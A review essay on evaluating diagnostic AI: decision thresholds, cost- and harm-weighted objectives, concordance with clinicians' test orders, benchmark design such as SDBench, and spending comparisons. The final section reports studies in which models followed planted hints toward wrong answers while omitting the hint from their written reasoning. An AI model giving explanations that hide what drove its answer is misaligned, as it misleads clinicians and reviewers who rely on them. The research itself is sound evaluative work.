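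### Thresholds for testing and treating

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease that divide patients into three groups. Below the testing threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the clinician should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only when the patient's probability of disease lies between the two thresholds.

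With the costs in the dissection example, the testing threshold is:

p = [t + (1 − specificity) × f] / [sensitivity × m + (1 − specificity) × f]

Here t is the cost of the test, f the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a missed case. The lower threshold is 5.5/980.5, or 0.56%, so a patient at 2% is well above it. The upper threshold depends on the harm of treating a healthy person. If treatment without a scan did 200 units of harm to each healthy patient, the upper threshold would be 89%.

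A test does not help a doctor choose a treatment if every possible result leads to the same one. A National Academies Press text describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at either probability does not need the test to make that decision. A probability-change label would still reward the test whenever its result made the correct diagnosis more probable.

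The same problem arises when treatment is impossible or unwanted. In the dissection example, the scan is worthwhile only if detecting a case prevents more than 280 units of loss. A frail patient who could not survive surgery, or one who would refuse it, might gain less than that from a diagnosis. Yet the scan would change the probabilities as much as it would for a patient who went straight to surgery.

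According to *the threshold model revisited*, the original version of Pauker and Kassirer's approach did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. The approach also assumes that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests return a number, and a clinician can choose a different cut-off for a patient who was at higher risk to begin with. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this flexibility biases the thresholds towards too little testing.

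### Real thresholds for the same disease

In *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography* (2013), Taylor and Iyer calculated thresholds for dissection using realistic harms instead of invented units. They compared health outcomes but not financial costs. CT angiography was better than no testing when the probability of dissection was above 0.03%. This threshold is low because treatment saves many lives and the scan rarely does harm. Compared with D-dimer testing, CT was better only above 0.6%.

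The patient's age and the rate of cancer strongly affected these results. The probability that would justify considering CT ranged from 0.3% to 2.1%, depending on age. A 2% probability could therefore justify considering CT for a patient of one age but not for a patient of another.

Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024), in *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, added money to the comparison. Acute aortic syndrome is a group of emergencies that includes dissection. Their model covers emergency patients with compatible symptoms, 0.26% of whom have the syndrome. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The strategies use a risk score from 0 to 3, based on the patient's medical history, pain and examination. These are the results for a typical hospital with 3,281 such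 patients a year:

| Who gets a CT scan | Scans per year | Cases found | Cases missed | Cost per extra QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | – |
| Patients with a score above 1 | 275 | 3.6 | 5.0 | £15,990 |
| The same, plus patients with a score of 1 and a raised D-dimer | 1,085 | 7.9 | 0.6 | £25,789 |

A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY would choose the second strategy and miss five cases a year, while one that pays up to £30,000 would choose the third and miss fewer than one. Test accuracy and the probability of disease are the same for both services, so their choices differ only because of how much they will pay per QALY. Finding nearly all of the remaining cases would cost more than £137,000 per QALY. Scanning everybody would produce slightly less health than the most cautious selective strategy, because the model includes a 0.15% chance that a scan causes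 cancer.

Time and capacity also matter. The model assumes that 80% of patients with a tear in the most dangerous position survive for two months if doctors diagnose it promptly, compared with 50% if they miss it at first. D-dimer is cheap, but Thokala and colleagues warn that waiting several hours for the result could harm patients and make the strategy less cost-effective. They also estimate that a typical hospital now does about 298 of these scans a year, so it might not be able to do 1,085.

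### Clinicians' view of choices based on information

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students to review ACTMED, which chooses tests by their expected effect on the probability of disease. The five evaluators each judged three decisions per simulated work-up, with 10 work-ups for each of three diseases, making 450 judgements in total. They rated 94.5% of the choices and the resulting changes in risk as clinically reasonable. Several clinicians said the method resembled their own reasoning when no guideline applied.

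They also described situations in which practice departs from Bayesian reasoning. Sometimes a protocol prescribes a particular test, such as a PCR test for COVID-19, and sometimes clinicians routinely run screening that finds little, such as a broad panel of cancer tests. The prescribed test may serve a purpose beyond the individual diagnosis, such as infection control, while the routine screening may just be habit. A developer would want to include the prescribed test in the objective but not the routine screening.

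The review is good evidence that clinicians can accept choices based on information gain, but weaker evidence that it captures what they care about. A clinician can judge a choice reasonable without thinking it the best one, and the 450 judgements cover only 90 separate decisions. The datasets consist mainly of blood tests and simple measurements, which seldom harm anyone, and costs played no part in the choices.

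ACTMED's stopping rule would fail in the dissection example. The rule requires a test to provide enough information to move the probability some way towards 0.5, a threshold that makes sense only when a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. Starting from 2%, even the most lenient of the three published settings requires about 0.31 bits, but the scan's expected gain is 0.08. If the simulated results occurred in realistic proportions, ACTMED would therefore stop without ordering the scan.

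### Writing the missing values into the objective

Developers can add these values to the objective. CDPR already subtracts test costs from its score, and a program can calculate value of information. But the calculation can be slow, because the program has to consider what the clinician would do after each possible result. *GraphDx* (2026) describes a full calculation as requiring too much computation for real-time use and instead ranks tests by a ratio of estimated information to cost. A ratio like this discourages expensive tests, but it gives the dissection scan the same score whether a missed case counts as a loss of 1,000 units or 10.

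Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, include the harm of a missed disease directly. Their planner, CaRDI, asks questions and then returns a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives that the clinician should keep in mind. It chooses questions to reduce this loss:

Loss = λ × [leading diagnosis is wrong] + (1 − λ) × weighted share of the correct differential left off the list

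The bracketed term is 1 if the diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right. Severe diseases count double in the second part. For that part, CaRDI keeps a separate set of probabilities, called the safety belief, because a disease can belong on the list without being the most likely diagnosis.

Before each question, CaRDI estimates the loss from stopping now and adds a safety margin based on how much such estimates underestimated the loss in 441 other cases. It then looks up to two questions ahead and continues only if the expected reduction in loss is large enough to justify asking. The actual loss exceeded the estimate in 7% of cases with the margin and 37% without it.

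Zhou and colleagues tested the objective by replacing it with entropy while leaving the probabilities and search settings unchanged. On 490 cases covering 49 diseases, using the clinical loss instead of entropy reduced that loss by 21.5%. The share of cases in which the final list omitted a severe disease fell from 39.0% to 29.9%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 96.4% with the clinical loss and 96.6% with entropy, so counting only correct diagnoses would not have shown the improvement.

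In one of their cases, a patient with a cough had viral pharyngitis, an infection of the throat. The entropy-based version asked about pain, and its uncertainty fell from 0.718 to 0.624 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it then favoured the wrong diagnosis, a general respiratory infection. CaRDI asked about sweating, and its uncertainty rose slightly to 0.723, but it favoured the right diagnosis. The question that lowered entropy led to the worse answer, although little was at stake medically.

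The severity weight contributed little. When every disease had the same weight, the share of cases with a severe omission was only 0.8 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. Removing the safety belief, by contrast, tripled the loss. CaRDI also benefited from listing more diagnoses, an average of 15 per patient compared with 3.8 for a version of ACTMED adapted to the same cases. When both could return only three, CaRDI's loss was about 13% lower than ACTMED's. The loss doesn't penalize listing too many diseases, but in a hospital each extra one could lead to another test.

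CaRDI therefore addresses part of the problem. Its benchmark includes only questions about symptoms and medical history, all treated as equally burdensome, so the planner never has to account for a scan's radiation or a biopsy's complications. The benchmark also ends with a diagnosis, so it doesn't account for whether the answer would change the treatment.

### Rewards for confidence and cost

LA-CDM takes the price of each test into account. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained it on the same collection of abdominal cases that Shen and colleagues used (*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). One part of the system names the most likely disease and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. The other decides whether to order a test or make the diagnosis. Both parts use the same language model, and training alternates between three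 goals.

For accuracy, the model learns to name the confirmed diagnosis from the results available at that point. For confidence, its reward is log(c) when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong, where c is its confidence as a fraction. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is −0.1 for a right answer and −2.3 for a wrong one, before rescaling. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting calibrated confidence. For efficiency, the model receives a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, minus the cost of the tests it ordered.

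The test costs come from the 2025 price list of the hospital that treated the patients. A CT scan costs $1,306, an MRI scan $4,866 and a complete blood count $71. The developers scaled the prices so that ordering every test exactly cancels the reward for a correct diagnosis. All the tests together cost $9,890, so the reward is equivalent to $9,890 in hospital charges, whichever of the four diseases the patient has.

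The cost term cut LA-CDM's cost per patient by a modest 9%, from $1,428 to $1,296, and lowered its average accuracy across the four diseases from 82.3% to 81.3%. The model responded strongly when the developers made the blood count extremely expensive in another experiment. It ordered the test in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%, and its diagnoses became somewhat less accurate. Developers can therefore change a policy's behaviour through the objective, including by mistake if they choose a price badly.

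Hospital charges also leave out the radiation, pain and waiting time that a test can involve. A CT scan has the same price for a 20-year-old as for an 80-year-old, although Taylor and Iyer found that age could change the decision. The reward for a correct diagnosis is the same for a patient who needs an operation tonight as for one who could safely wait.

### When "critical" means diagnostic

Rewarding important evidence might seem a more direct way to capture clinical priorities. Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, do this with a training method called SIFT. Before training, a language model reads each patient's record and confirmed diagnosis and scores every fact from 0 (irrelevant to the diagnosis) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). The training reward is:

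R = (α × CR + β) × correct + η × CR − λ × steps used / steps allowed

CR is the share of a record's total importance score that the agent uncovered. If a record contains four facts with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent finds the first and third, CR is 4/6. The Greek letters are weights that the developers set. Finding important facts increases the reward for a correct diagnosis and, when η is above zero, also earns some reward after a wrong one.

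SIFT raised the accuracy of the Kimi-K2.5 model from 56.8% to 61.3% on abdominal cases, and from 37.8% to 42.4% on a set of mostly rare diseases. The test sets contained only 75 and 81 cases, so each gain amounts to three or four patients. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, also improved overall after training with SIFT but diagnosed only 35% of pancreatitis cases correctly, the lowest of any model compared. Pancreatitis has no single decisive finding, since doctors diagnose it from any two of three criteria.

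The scores measure how well a fact establishes the patient's actual diagnosis, not how dangerous it would be to lack that fact. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have reflux, a scan that rules out dissection does little to establish reflux, so it would probably score close to zero. SIFT would then give the agent almost no credit for the scan that the worked example strongly favours.

The reward also penalizes each step but has no term for the price or risk of a test. In one case, SIFT-trained models found the cause of a six-week-old infant's bowel problem with contrast imaging and a colonoscopy, and the colonoscopy counted as one step, the same as a question to the parents. SIFT's simulator, like He and colleagues', invented results when they were missing from the record. In 16 runs of a mercury-poisoning case, the invented blood levels differed by up to two orders of magnitude.

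### Who chooses the weights

In CaRDI, the researchers chose the penalties themselves and describe their severity weights as an approximation of clinical consequences. A severe omission counts twice as much as any other omission, and the wrong leading diagnosis counts as much as a completely wrong list. Each question carries a penalty of 0.02, and a wrong leading diagnosis carries the same penalty as 25 questions. In the dissection example, by comparison, a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. LA-CDM took its relative prices from a hospital's billing department, and SIFT used a language model to rate importance.

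Clinicians can at least dispute these choices. Thokala and colleagues' study team included a survivor of acute aortic syndrome and a relative of someone who had died from it, and a patient group commented on the assumptions. Developers of diagnostic AI could do the same. They could also report harms and costs separately so that each hospital can apply its own weights. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) reports dangerous missed diagnoses and spending separately for emergency chest-pain cases. Developers could also rank the outcomes without putting numbers on them.

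A language model may not use the right weights even when it has them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers need to distinguish between models that make errors because they lack information about costs and models that have this information but fail to act on it. Better weights would correct only the errors caused by missing information.

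Some of what clinicians weigh is missing from the data. LA-CDM can learn only from tests that the hospital's doctors ordered, so its developers expect it to skip unnecessary tests within existing practice, not to discover new strategies. A record may show that a patient had no scan but not that the patient declined one. A system could ask patients about their wishes before recommending a test, but a developer can't recover those wishes from old records that don't mention them.

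Clinical judgement is harder to add because nobody has fully described it. Thokala and colleagues found that if clinicians first excluded patients they considered at zero risk, the strategy that needed 1,085 scans a year would need only 465, and would be cost-effective even at £20,000 per QALY. But the researchers don't know how clinicians make this judgement or whether it is accurate, so developers can't yet write it into an objective. Clinician labels do reflect this judgement, but they also reflect habit, workload and everything else that influences an order.

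## Comparing AI work-ups with clinicians' work-ups

Clinicians' orders reflect some judgement that nobody has written down, so an AI that orders the same tests might also diagnose more accurately. Researchers can check this by running an AI on cases clinicians have already worked up and comparing the tests and diagnoses. Few studies report both for the same patients. In one that does, the system that followed hospital records more closely was also more accurate, but testing on old records favours such a system anyway. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which beat physicians by a wide margin on simulated cases, did not learn from clinicians' orders.

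### How concordance is computed

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* introduces a diagnostic agent called DxEvolve and compares its work-ups with hospital records in four ways. For laboratory tests, a program first merges different codes for the same test. It then treats the agent's tests and the recorded tests as two sets. Precision is the share of the agent's tests that also appear in the record, and recall is the share of the recorded tests that the agent ordered. The set-level F1 score combines them:

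F1 = 2 × tests in both sets / (agent's tests + recorded tests)

Suppose clinicians ordered 20 tests for a patient, and four of them were unnecessary. Four agents work up the same patient:

| What the agent orders | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the 16 useful tests | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 12 useful tests and the 4 unnecessary ones | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
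| All 20 tests and 5 others | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The second agent did better than the clinicians, the third may have missed the diagnosis, and the fourth ordered more tests than necessary, but all three get the same score. Only the agent that ordered exactly the clinicians' 20 tests, including the four unnecessary ones, scores 1. If 20–30% of inpatient tests are unnecessary, as research cited earlier suggests, an agent that dropped exactly those tests would score between 0.82 and 0.89. It would score lower if it also added useful tests that the clinicians had overlooked.

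DxEvolve's developers calculate the imaging score in the same way, but each item pairs a type of scan with a region of the body, and both must match. An abdominal CT therefore gets no credit if the hospital did an abdominal ultrasound instead, even if either scan would have settled the diagnosis.

The third measure scores the order of the broad types of investigation. If the reference order is examination, laboratory tests, imaging, and the agent orders laboratory tests, then examines the patient, then orders imaging, two of the three pairs are in the right order and the score is 0.67. When the agent and the record have fewer than two types in common, the score is 1. The fourth measure gives a 1 to any agent that examines the patient at some point. These two measures are easy to satisfy. An agent with perfect scores on both and 0.60 on each of the measures for laboratory tests and imaging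 would average 0.80.

A concordance score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a second clinician would have matched the same record. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a study that could provide this comparison. Its agent, MIRA, and ten physicians worked on hospital cases under identical conditions, and each patient's reference included all the laboratory tests and imaging requested in the first 24 hours after admission. Scoring the physicians against that reference would show how much competent work-ups normally differ. However, some of those tests may have been ordered to monitor treatment or prepare for surgery rather than to reach a diagnosis.

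### DxEvolve: closer to the record and more accurate

DxEvolve uses a language model without changing its weights. After each practice case, it writes a note on the kind of patient, the tests worth ordering and the findings that distinguish the possible diagnoses. It can retrieve the note when a similar patient arrives. The developers built notes from 2,000 cases and tested DxEvolve on 400 others, all from the collection of abdominal emergencies that Shen and colleagues used. DxEvolve could request an examination, laboratory tests or imaging, and had up to 20 steps to reach a diagnosis.

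Across the language models tested, DxEvolve's average concordance was 0.89. The baseline, an earlier agent that also requests evidence step by step but keeps no notes, scored 0.68. DxEvolve's accuracy was 11.2% higher on average. It also followed guidelines more closely, as measured by a score based on whether the agent examined the patient first, ordered the recommended types of laboratory test and chose a suitable first scan. The developers meant this score to detect gross deviations and do not claim that there is one best work-up for every patient.

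These results fit the idea that resembling clinicians improves diagnosis, but the two systems differ in more than their choice of tests. DxEvolve's notes contain advice on interpreting findings as well as on choosing tests, and the advice on interpretation could improve accuracy even if the agent ordered the same tests. DxEvolve was 9.1% more accurate with the notes than without. In cases where the notes corrected a diagnosis, an unusually large share of the retrieved notes came from earlier cases the system had misdiagnosed, which suggests that it gained a good deal from studying its own mistakes.

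A more informative analysis would measure whether a single system was right more often in cases where its tests matched those in the record. Even that could mislead, because straightforward patients may be easier to diagnose and also more likely to receive standard tests.

The developers also tested the notes, which were based on patients in Boston, on translated records from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. The notes improved accuracy by 5% there, compared with 9.1% in Boston. Some of the advice was probably specific to the Boston hospital, although the patients and documentation differed too. For liver abscess and urinary tract infection, which were absent from the practice cases, the notes improved accuracy by 4.5%. That estimate is rough because only 50 patients had either disease.

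On a separate set of 80 cases, DxEvolve diagnosed 90.4% correctly with its best language models, while clinicians in an earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, diagnosed 88.8% correctly. The difference is little more than one patient. The clinicians received the complete record, whereas DxEvolve had to request each piece of evidence. Because the clinicians never chose any tests, we can't use this comparison to judge whether DxEvolve chooses tests better than clinicians do.

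### How replaying records rewards resemblance

When agents are tested on replayed patient records, concordance and accuracy can rise together even if the clinicians' choices were no better than the alternatives. Suppose two agents interpret scans equally well, and the hospital gave a patient an ultrasound. The first agent requests an ultrasound, receives the report and makes the diagnosis. The second requests a CT, which would have shown the same thing, but the record contains no CT report, so the agent must try something else or guess. The first agent then scores higher on both concordance and accuracy.

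The effect could be large. The records had answers to little more than half of the inquiries that the Shenzhen system MedRIA made about emergency patients, and its developers attributed its lower accuracy to the missing answers. An agent that requested the same information as the physicians would have had fewer gaps. DxEvolve's test cases also come from hospital records, so it may have beaten the baseline partly because more of its requests returned a result.

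### MAI-DxO: simulated cases with an answer to every specific request

Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on SDBench, a benchmark they designed to avoid penalizing unusual requests. It contains 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

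A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only in response to a suitable request. It follows rules written by physicians, such as refusing to interpret results, rejecting vague requests like "blood work", and withholding a scan until somebody orders it.

In pilot studies, many requests concerned facts missing from the published case. The gatekeeper originally replied that these were unavailable. The researchers realised that this reply showed participants they had left the expected path and discouraged other valid lines of investigation, so they changed the gatekeeper to invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 real and invented responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but after discussion they concluded that none had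 given away the diagnosis.

Another language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the diagnosis omits or slightly misstates a detail but would lead to largely the same treatment. Physicians checked the grader on 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 made by humans. Agreement was good for the AI's diagnoses (a kappa of 0.70) and better for the humans' (0.87). When the physicians disagreed with the grader, they usually considered it too strict.

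The version published in *Science* in October 2026 added a set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. The article also reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on the emergency cases and physicians scored 47%.

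Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the conditions they worked under clearly matter. They also worked individually, without the specialists a hospital would normally call in for cases this hard, so the 47-point gap overstates MAI-DxO's advantage over a whole hospital. The 33-point gap on emergency cases is more relevant to everyday work, but it also comes from a simulation in which nobody examined a patient.

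MAI-DxO borrows its organisation from medicine. One language model plays five roles:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- The second chooses up to three tests per round that best distinguish between them.
- The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- The fourth argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
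- The fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

Physicians helped design these roles. The developers wrote instructions for existing models instead of training one to copy physicians' orders. This approach raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. With o3, the main benefit was the lower cost described earlier.

MAI-DxO's results on SDBench show that a system can diagnose simulated patients very accurately without training on clinicians' orders. SDBench does not measure concordance, so we can't tell how closely MAI-DxO's tests resemble those of the doctors who treated the original patients. We also can't tell whether departing from clinicians' habits caused the improvement. The model may know about more rare diseases than any one physician, in which case it might have done well with the physicians' tests too.

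### Costs in SDBench

SDBench charges $300 for a physician visit, which covers any number of consecutive questions and ends when the participant orders a test. Ten questions cost $300 if asked in a row but $900 if spread over three visits, so participants save money by asking everything they can before the first test. To price the tests, another program converts each order into a standard billing code and looks it up in a large American health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the other prices.

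In the 2025 preprint, physicians' work-ups cost an average of $2,963 per case, compared with $2,397 for MAI-DxO at its standard setting and $7,184 at a setting designed for maximum accuracy. For the *Science* version, EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO at a cost-optimized setting diagnosed 81% of the hard cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. According to Reuters, the researchers again found that MAI-DxO's work-ups cost less than those designed by doctors.

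The physicians in the preprint spent that money while getting only 20% of the cases right. Doctors who don't recognise a disease may keep ordering tests in the hope of a clue, so it is easier to spend less than these physicians than to spend less than a specialist who knows what to look for. Much of the skill in controlling costs in ordinary practice also lies in recognising patients who need no tests. The 304 hard cases give little opportunity to show this skill, because every patient has something seriously wrong.

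### The Wharton simulation: an agent and an expert on the same patients

SDBench puts no time pressure on the doctor. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a commercial training simulation where patients can deteriorate and every case has a 20-minute limit. The agent saw screenshots, listened to recorded lung sounds and chose from the same menus as human users. It played each of four cases 60 times. The researchers compared its sessions with 14,691 sessions by medical students and with those of one emergency physician, who played each case once.

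The cases were low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency department. In the three emergency cases, the agent stabilized the patient in 95.0% of runs and the students in 89.3%. The agent and the students named the correct diagnosis about equally often (82.8% and 83.6%). The expert completed the stroke and pneumonia cases but ran out of time on heart failure, which the researchers attribute mainly to the unfamiliar controls.

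The two cases the researchers describe in most detail do not suggest that resembling the expert made the agent more accurate. In the low blood sugar case, the expert recognised the problem from the monitors and finished in six steps. The agent gathered more information before treating and took 12.7 steps on average, but it reached the correct diagnosis in 97% of runs. In the pneumonia case, the agent took about as many steps as the expert (31.2 and 31) and gave treatments in a similar order, but it chose the expected diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for the students.

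In the pneumonia case, the agent's errors were mostly in naming the diagnosis. It often chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while stating in its reasoning that the patient had pneumonia. The patient would have received antibiotics either way. The wording of the answer options can change measured accuracy a great deal, which is a reason to be wary of any correlation between concordance and diagnostic accuracy.

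The agent talked to patients much less than humans did. Across the three emergency cases, it had 22% of the recommended conversations, compared with 62% for the students. In the pneumonia case, the expert spoke to the patient first, while the agent usually started with the monitors and began several treatments before asking any questions. A concordance score that covered only laboratory tests and imaging would not reflect this difference.

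The agent's tests also cost more than the expert's, averaging $660 compared with $346 in the two cases that the expert completed. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the prices came from an insurer's fee list and the expert's figure is based on two sessions. Meincke and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the expert could treat confidently with fewer results. The agent's spending was similar to the students' or lower.

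Variation between the agent's repeated runs limits what concordance can measure. The researchers compared every pair of runs on the same case using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of actions the two runs share by the number of distinct actions across both. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.76, equivalent to F1 scores of roughly 0.81 to 0.86. Only 3–8% of runs followed the most common sequence for the first ten steps. An agent that varies this much can't reliably score close to 1 against any single reference, including its own previous run. These figures cover treatments and monitoring as well as tests, so they don't apply directly to DxEvolve.

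The researchers also asked the agent for its diagnostic probabilities as it worked. In 67 longer runs, its probability for the true diagnosis changed by an average of 14.9 points per step early on and 6.2 points later. They take this as a sign that the agent ordered the most informative tests first. But later changes would tend to shrink even if an agent ordered its tests at random, because a nearly settled differential has less room to change. Comparing the agent's sequence with the same tests in random order would distinguish the two explanations.

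### Why the cost results diverge

Stanford researchers reported in October 2026 that language models recommended care costing about three times as much as the care treating physicians ordered. MAI-DxO, by contrast, produced savings, but the two comparisons differ in the clinicians involved and in how the AI makes its choices.

| AI system | Human comparison | AI cost relative to human cost |
|---|---|---|
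| MAI-DxO with o3 (2025 preprint) | Physicians solving simulated hard cases | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt (2025 preprint) | The same physicians | 0.9 |
| o3 with a plain prompt (2025 preprint) | The same physicians | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Wharton simulation | One emergency physician, two cases | 1.9 |
| Language models in the Stanford study | Treating physicians | About 3 |

The physicians in SDBench did not know the case beforehand. They had only a short description and a gatekeeper to question, and most of them never found the diagnosis. The Stanford study used the orders of the patients' own doctors. A treating doctor can often rule out a disease by looking at the patient, and may know things that never reach the written record. In the model of aortic emergencies by Thokala and colleagues, letting clinicians exclude patients they considered at zero risk cut the number of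 scans by more than half. An AI working from text cannot rule out diseases this way, so it may recommend a test instead.

The AI's instructions matter just as much. MAI-DxO has a role dedicated to resisting expensive tests, and it can check the total cost so far before ordering more. Without these instructions, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians on the same cases, which is close to the Stanford ratio. Meincke and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no incentive to save money, and it spent nearly twice as much as the expert. These results suggest that capable models tend to spend heavily on tests unless told not to. GPT-4o was an exception, spending slightly less than the physicians with a plain prompt, but it diagnosed only 49.3% of the cases correctly.

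The type of patient probably contributes as well. In a published case chosen for its difficulty, an expensive test has a fair chance of revealing the diagnosis. In a more typical patient, the same test will usually come back normal and add to the bill without settling anything. A policy that looks economical on SDBench could therefore be wasteful in a general clinic. Treating physicians, for their part, may save money by skipping tests that some of their patients needed. Researchers can't tell from a cost ratio whether lower spending reflects efficiency or missed care unless they also know what happened to the patients.

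### Tests that nobody performed

The missing test results that cause selective labels in training also affect evaluation. If a clinician never ordered a test, a replayed record has no result for it, and researchers can't tell whether an AI was right to request it. The recorded diagnosis doesn't fully solve the problem, because it came from the same work-up. If the clinicians missed a second disease, it will be missing from both the results and the reference answer.

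Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing results might matter. Suppose an agent diagnoses 80 of 100 replayed patients correctly, and in 12 of the 20 failures it had requested a test with no recorded result. With those results, its accuracy would have been between 80%, if none of them had helped, and 92%, if all of them had led it to the right diagnosis. This assumes that the extra results would not have made any of the correct diagnoses wrong. The records don't contain enough information to narrow this range. Replay benchmarks usually count the 12 as errors, which puts the agent at the bottom of the range. Clinicians aren't penalized this way, because they received the result of every test they completed.

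Scoring by concordance makes the penalty worse, because each test the agent orders that isn't in the record lowers its precision, whether the test was wasteful or would have found the disease two days earlier. A developer who picks the version with the highest F1 score will tend to discard both useful and wasteful departures from the record.

Inventing the missing results lets the work-up continue, but it introduces a different bias. SDBench's gatekeeper has access to the published diagnosis and generates findings that fit it. An unusual test can therefore support that diagnosis or come back unremarkable, but it can't show that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. The invented results may also be less informative than real ones, as Zhu and colleagues found with other language models acting as simulators. Physicians reviewed the gatekeeper's responses for leaks and other inappropriate content,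 but they could not compare an invented blood count with the one the patient would have had.

A purpose-built simulation like the one in the Wharton study uses programmed patients, so users can choose any test on the menu, whether or not a particular doctor once ordered it. Results are consistent between users, and the patients respond to treatment. But someone has to write each patient, and the writer's assumptions determine which tests turn out to be useful. Four such cases can show that an agent can manage a deteriorating patient, but not how often its unusual choices would help real patients.

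Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. There will be no gatekeeper, and nobody will know the patients' diagnoses in advance. But if the hospital performs only the tests that its physicians want, the tests that only MAI-DxO requests will still have no results. To score those requests, the hospital would have to perform at least some of the extra tests, with the patients' consent and only where the risk is acceptable.

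## Why inspecting the model does not settle which strategy is better

When an AI requests a test that the hospital never performed, a reviewer has no result to judge the request by but can examine the model instead. In the embolism case described at the start, Decision2Care ordered a chest CT for a patient with abdominal pain. Before the result came back, a reviewer would have wanted to know whether the model ordered the scan because of something medically relevant, such as the patient's recent operation (which makes clots more likely), or because of a quirk of the hospital's records.

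A reviewer can read the model's reasoning if the model writes it out, and with almost any model can remove a finding and see how the output changes. For some simple models, software can also prove which findings guarantee a given output. These methods can reveal what a choice depended on, but they can't show whether patients benefit from it.

### Written reasoning can omit what drove the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test this, they change something in the question and check whether the answer and the reasoning change with it.

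*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered 86–92% of them correctly. When the researchers added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from a hint.

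This is strong evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. A referral letter that names the wrong disease might have a similar effect in a hospital. Newer models may behave differently. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any explanation is selective, and the steps it includes may also have affected the answer. But a reviewer looking for spurious influences needs to know about the hint.

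Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical facts in exam questions. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". A small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases.

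An unchanged answer may still be right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could also detect a changed detail, classify it as irrelevant and omit it from its output. It is more telling that accuracy stayed about the same both when the researchers corrupted the reasoning and when they asked for answers without any. The 11 models were all fairly small, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best current systems.

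Another approach is to remove the facts that a model cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues removed individual reasoning steps instead, which changed the answer about 10% of the time.

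These low figures don't prove that the models invented the other reasons. If a patient has three findings that each point to appendicitis, removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. Some of the changes that did occur may not mean that the model relied on what was removed, either. In Bolla and colleagues' data, answers changed after a removal more often on questions where a model's answers already varied between repeated runs, a pattern that random switching would also produce.

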